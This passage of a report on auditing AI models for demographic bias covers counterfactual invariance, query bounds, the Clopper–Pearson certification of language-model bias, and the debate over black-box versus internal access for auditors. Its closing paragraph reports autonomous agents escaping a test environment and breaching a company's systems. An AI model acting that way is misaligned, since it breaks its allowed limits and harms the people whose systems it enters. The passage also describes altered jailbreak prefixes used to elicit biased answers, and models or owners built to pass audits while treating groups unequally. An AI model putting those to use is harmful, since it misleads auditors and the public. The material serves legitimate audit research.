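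The hedging gap is also small. The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it reports is a multiple of 1/30 after rounding, which suggests that the figures are counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedges in 30 answers to the young men and 12 in 30 to the older women, a difference of one hedge per three answers.

Counting words can't show whether the advice itself differed. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, propose a definition that covers content as well as tone. Let *x* and *x′* be two prompts that differ only in the demographic information, and let *H*(*Y*) be everything in an answer *Y* that matters for the task, including its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone. The model is counterfactually invariant if, for every possible *h*,

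$$p\bigl(H(Y)=h\mid x\bigr)\approx p\bigl(H(Y)=h\mid x'\bigr)$$

Two answers can therefore use different words, as long as they give the same advice. No formula can extract *H* from free text, so Demir and colleagues used three language models as judges. The judges rated whether the substance, the assumed level of ability and the tone stayed the same, and whether the answer made needless comments about the person's identity.

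A model should sometimes change its answer when a demographic detail changes. For example, advice on cancer screening should differ between women and men, but corrections to a cover letter should not. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed in gender or race, and labelled each pair by whether the answers should match, should differ, or could do either. They acknowledge that people may dispute these labels.

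They used pairs that called for the same answer to study reinforcement learning, a standard training stage in which a model learns to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. They started with a small model they had trained only on text that didn't mention people. It was consistent across groups but not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but less consistent, and the resulting model got the lowest ratings on all four of the judges' criteria. One reason is that the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

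One attempted fix was to train the model to predict similar next words for both prompts. This worked well on tests with fixed choices, such as DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions, but much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short remarks about the person's identity. A hiring model could likewise make the same decision about two candidates but write them different feedback, and a test that recorded only the decision would miss the difference.

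The most successful repair compared the quality of the answers to the two prompts. Scoring each answer under its own prompt would be misleading. If answers to the woman's prompt average 4 points and answers to the man's average 5, the man's answers may be better, or the reward model may add a point whenever the prompt mentions a man. Demir and colleagues therefore scored both sets of answers under each prompt, changing the gender references in the answers to match. If both sets average 4 under the woman's prompt and 5 under the man's, the answers are equally good and the difference comes from the reward model.

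The judges rated the model highest when it was trained to close the remaining gaps, and this training improved helpfulness about as much as ordinary training did. But the judges are also language models and may be biased themselves. None of the repairs made the model as consistent as it had been before reinforcement learning.

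## What access each method needs and what it buys

A tester's access to the model affects how much work a test takes and how strong a conclusion its result supports. A flip rate is estimated from a sample, so it can be too high or too low. The distance found by a counterfactual search is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. A guarantee holds either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability.

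Two papers propose ways to give auditors guarantees without showing them the model's weights. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries an auditor saves if the model's owner supplies explanations. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on how often a language model gives unbiased answers. The table compares these methods with the others.

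| Method | What changes | What it measures | Access | Queries | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFAI | Any feature | Distance to the nearest counterfactual | Decisions, plus a dataset | Up to 500,000 per person on Adult | Upper bound on each distance |
| Attacks on face classifiers | Pixels | Distance to the boundary, by group | Gradients | Repeated gradient steps per photograph | Upper bound on each distance |
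| Randomised smoothing | Pixels, by random noise | Distance to the boundary, by group | Decisions | Many noisy copies per photograph | Lower bound for a smoothed model |
| Burden | Features of rejected applicants | Average recourse cost, by group | Decisions, plus a dataset | One search per rejected person | Upper bound for each group, estimate of the gap |
| Identity-term swaps | Words that name a group | Change in toxicity score | Scores | One per version of each comment | Estimate |
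| Themis | Protected attribute | Share of possible inputs that flip | Decisions | 664 inputs and their swapped copies | Estimate, within 5 points at 99% confidence |
| ADF | Protected attribute and other features | Discriminatory inputs | Gradients | Thousands of inputs | Confirmed examples, but no rate |
| Gender swap and matched paraphrase | Words that show gender | Shift beyond the paraphrase's | Probabilities | Three per case | Estimate with a significance test |
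| Résumé swaps | Name | Gap in interview rates | Decisions | One per version of each résumé | Estimate |
| New York's bias audit | Nothing | Impact ratio | Records of past decisions | None | Exact for those records |
| Owner's explanations (Yadav and colleagues) | Any feature | Whether a linear model uses a feature | Decisions and exact counterfactuals | 1 | Proof, if the owner is honest |
| Random prefixes (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Group named in the prompt | Probability of unbiased answers | Text of the answers | 100 per certificate | Bounds at 95% confidence |

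Upper bounds on two groups' distances do not give a bound on the gap between them. If a search finds average distances of 2 for group A and 3 for group B, the true averages could be 2 and 1, which would reverse the gap.

### What each further level of access adds

Output probabilities reveal shifts that leave the decision unchanged, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. A tester who sees only a language model's answers can detect the same shift by asking repeatedly, but needs about 70 answers to each version of the prompt before the difference reaches two standard errors. With probabilities, one query per version is enough. But as Yang and colleagues note, the owners of some closed models, including Claude, don't provide these probabilities, and next-word probabilities aren't meaningful for open-ended answers such as career advice.

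Gradients help a search find closer counterfactuals, which tightens its upper bound. A tester who sees only scores can estimate a gradient by changing one input value at a time. That takes three queries for the loan model's income and tenure, but about 150,000 for a typical ImageNet image. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones.

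In Du and Chen's comparison of search tools, white-box tools such as ADF clearly outperformed black-box ones on neural networks, but only slightly on other models. Gradients are harder to use on text because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Testers can sometimes attack a closed model without access to its internals by calculating the attack on an open model first. Casper and colleagues say this produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

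A tester who has the model's weights can prove that no input in a given range changes the decision. Suppose Lee has 3 years in the job and an income anywhere from 54 to 66. The loan model's weights put the score between 69 and 81, so the model rejects every such application. For a neural network, a program can carry a range like this through one layer at a time, but each layer makes the computed range somewhat wider than the true one. On large models the final range can be too wide to prove that the decision stays the same, and Chaudhary and colleagues say that existing programs of this type do not scale to language models. Randomised smoothing does not need the weights, but an earlier version of their paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), notes that running a smoothed language model takes orders of magnitude more computation than running the original.

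Access to a model's internals also lets an auditor edit them, as Karvonen and Marks did to shrink gaps in hiring decisions, and test what information they contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of checking whether a language model answers conservatives and liberals differently. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations which group the user belonged to, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of similar answers. An auditor could look for race in the same way, though if one classifier failed to find it, a better one might still succeed.

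With data about the people a model evaluates, a tester can scale distances by the typical spread of features such as income or job tenure. The model's weights don't contain this information, so the commercial version of CERTIFAI needs a dataset as well as queries. The dataset can be the owner's training data or another representative sample. If the sample leaves out people with long careers, the spread in tenure will look too small, and an extra year in the job will count as a larger step than it should. Henderson, Sharma and colleagues explain that users can also supply each person's protected attribute separately, so the tool can compare groups even if the model never receives that attribute.

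### What one honest explanation can prove

Yadav and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model is sensitive to a feature, such as gender. A model is sensitive if it gives different decisions for at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature. The auditor must always answer "no" if no such pairs exist, and must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if such pairs make up more than a share ε of all pairs.

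Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs, much as Themis does. If more than a share ε of pairs get different decisions, the chance that *m* random pairs all miss them is less than (1 − ε)*ᵐ*, so it is enough to test

$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, that is 300 pairs. A rarer bias requires more pairs, about 3,000 for ε at 0.1%.

Now suppose the owner returns the exact nearest counterfactual with each decision, and the auditor knows that the model is linear, meaning that it approves an input *x* when *w*·*x* + *b* is positive. The shortest path to a flat boundary runs along the weight vector *w*, so

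$$x'-x=-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

A feature differs between *x* and *x′* exactly when its weight isn't zero. One query is therefore enough to tell with certainty whether the feature differs, no matter how few pairs of inputs it affects.

If group B is coded as 0 and group A as 1, the loan model's weights are 1 for each thousand dollars of income, 10 for each year in the job and 15 for group. Dana is 5 points short, and the exact counterfactual adds about 0.015 to income, 0.15 to years and 0.23 to group. These changes are proportional to the weights, so the auditor learns that the model uses group and that switching group counts for as much as a year and a half in the job.

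However, the proof treats every feature as a number that can take any value, and no real applicant has a group of 0.23. If group can only be 0 or 1, Dana's nearest counterfactual is about 0.5 away and leaves group unchanged, because switching group would put it at least 1 away. An auditor who relied on the theorem would wrongly conclude that the model ignores group. The proof also requires straight-line distance. With the summed distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, the nearest counterfactual would usually change only one feature, so the auditor would learn nothing about the others.

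The single answer may also reveal more than the owner intends. It gives the auditor a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces, which together determine every decision a linear model makes. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with confidentiality and suggest zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving a claim without revealing the information behind it.

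Other explanations save fewer queries. For a decision tree, the owner can return the path of yes-or-no tests that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average is much lower. The auditor needed 11 queries on average to find out whether a tree with 188 nodes used gender in the Adult data, compared with 248 for random testing. For a tree with 1,030 nodes trained on credit data, the auditor needed 54 on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

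All of these savings assume that the owner answers honestly. If the owner answers every query from a different model, the auditor cannot detect it, so Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If the decisions are true but the counterfactuals may be false, the auditor can submit each counterfactual to see whether it gets a different decision. The auditor can also sample points closer to the original input. If any of them gets a different decision, the owner's counterfactual was not the nearest.

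That last check gets much weaker as the number of features grows. Suppose the boundary is flat and the owner reports a counterfactual twice as far away as the true one. With 10 features, about 4% of the points closer than the reported counterfactual lie across the boundary, so 100 samples would almost certainly expose the error. With 100 features, fewer than one in ten million of those points lie across it.

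*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can be trained to look fair when tested with a counterfactual search while treating groups unequally, so even access to a model's real outputs may not be enough to detect bias.

### Bounds on how often a language model gives unbiased answers

Chaudhary and colleagues need no explanations and make no assumptions about how the model works. They start with a pair of prompts that differ only in the group they name, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. They independently draw 50 random prefixes and put each one in front of both prompts. For each prefix, a separate program, the bias detector, labels the model's pair of answers biased or unbiased.

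If *k* of the *n* pairs are unbiased, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true probability of an unbiased pair. The lower limit is the probability at which a result of *k* or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability at which a result of *k* or fewer would be equally rare:

$$P(X\ge k\mid p_{\text{low}})=0.025,\qquad P(X\le k\mid p_{\text{high}})=0.025$$

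If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower limit is the solution to *p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, which is 0.93, so 7% of prefixes could still produce biased answers. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying language model systems, specifies 1,000 samples for a similar bias test. If all 1,000 were unbiased, the lower limit would be 0.996.

The researchers used three kinds of prefix. The simplest was a string of 100 random tokens. The second started with published jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), added text that encouraged biased answers, then mixed and randomly altered the results. The third added noise to a model's internal numerical representation of a jailbreak, which is possible only with open models. The table shows gender results for some of the models, all released in 2024 or earlier. The intervals are averages over 250 pairs of prompts.

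| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Bounds, random tokens | Unbiased, unaltered jailbreak | Bounds, altered jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

An ordinary swap test without prefixes would have found almost no difference between these models. The unaltered jailbreak also did not work on GPT-4, but altered versions sometimes did. On a test of racial stereotypes, the bounds for GPT-4 with altered jailbreaks were 93% to 100%, though it often refused to answer, which counts as unbiased.

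Each certificate covers one pair of prompts and one way of sampling prefixes. It describes how the model behaves on average, so it does not rule out a rare prefix that always produces a biased answer, which is what an attacker would look for. It also does not measure how often ordinary users get biased answers, since few of them begin a request with a jailbreak. A company could get a more relevant certificate by sampling from the prompts its own customers write.

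The interval accounts for randomness in drawing the prefixes but not for the bias detector's mistakes. Chaudhary and colleagues compared the gender detector with the majority view of three people on 490 pairs of answers, and the two agreed on 76% of them. People agreed with 93% of the detector's bias flags, but the detector missed half of the pairs that people considered biased. At those rates, if the detector flags 10% of pairs, people would consider about 19% biased. The researchers conclude that their bounds are probably too favourable to the models.

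The detector also flags a pair if either answer is derogatory enough by itself, so a model that insulted men and women equally would count as biased. The gender result therefore partly measures abusiveness. Running the same procedure with two prompts that both name women would show how many pairs the detector flags when the group doesn't change.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures. They also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, so a filter could hide the model's bias. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemini with its safety filters switched off for this reason. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying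 problem. A weak audit can also do harm if it leads regulators or the public to trust a model they shouldn't.

They also argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The two guarantees described here are consistent with that, since Yadav and colleagues assume a linear model and an honest owner, and Chaudhary and colleagues limit their claim to prompts drawn from a known distribution. But much of the case for white-box access is about finding worst-case failures, where gradients help most. An auditor who just wants the flip rate among a bank's real applicants needs only decisions and a sample of applications.

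*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. With it, auditors can use the same test on any type of model, query the model as often as they need, and see how the system would really behave. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle which audits need deeper access, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say.

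Owners resist deeper access mainly because of secrecy and security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours deep access for auditors but acknowledges that it could lead to leaks, theft or sabotage of valuable intellectual property or assets that matter for national security. Casper and colleagues add that an audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which would damage a company's reputation and might make it legally liable. They also report that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even black-box access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

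Casper and colleagues think owners can manage the risks of deeper access. An owner could run an auditor's white-box tests on its own servers without releasing the weights, or let auditors develop their tests on a mock model first. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as they already bind financial auditors. The technical solution, testing without releasing the weights, is the least developed, because some quantities an auditor might request would let someone reconstruct the weights.

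Until recently there was little evidence on how much access improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained a second network to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. Making the second network larger reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and giving the larger versions more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Adding access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs. An attribute swap also depends only on outputs, so testing more cases should improve it more than deeper access would. The finding is less likely to apply to nearest counterfactuals, where the tester has to locate the decision boundary.

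Access mattered far more when the owner cheated. In another experiment, the owner answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. A detector that saw only decisions had a 50% chance of rating a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, which is no better than guessing. Seeing the raw score raised this by 8 percentage points on average, the last internal layer added another 6, and the first internal layer added 5. An auditor who trusts the owner may therefore do better to negotiate for more queries, while one who doesn't has a stronger reason to ask for internal access. Even with every layer, the average was only about 69%, so cheating was still not easy to catch.

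In practice, auditors may get less access than either side of this debate recommends. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and the researchers could not query the main model involved.
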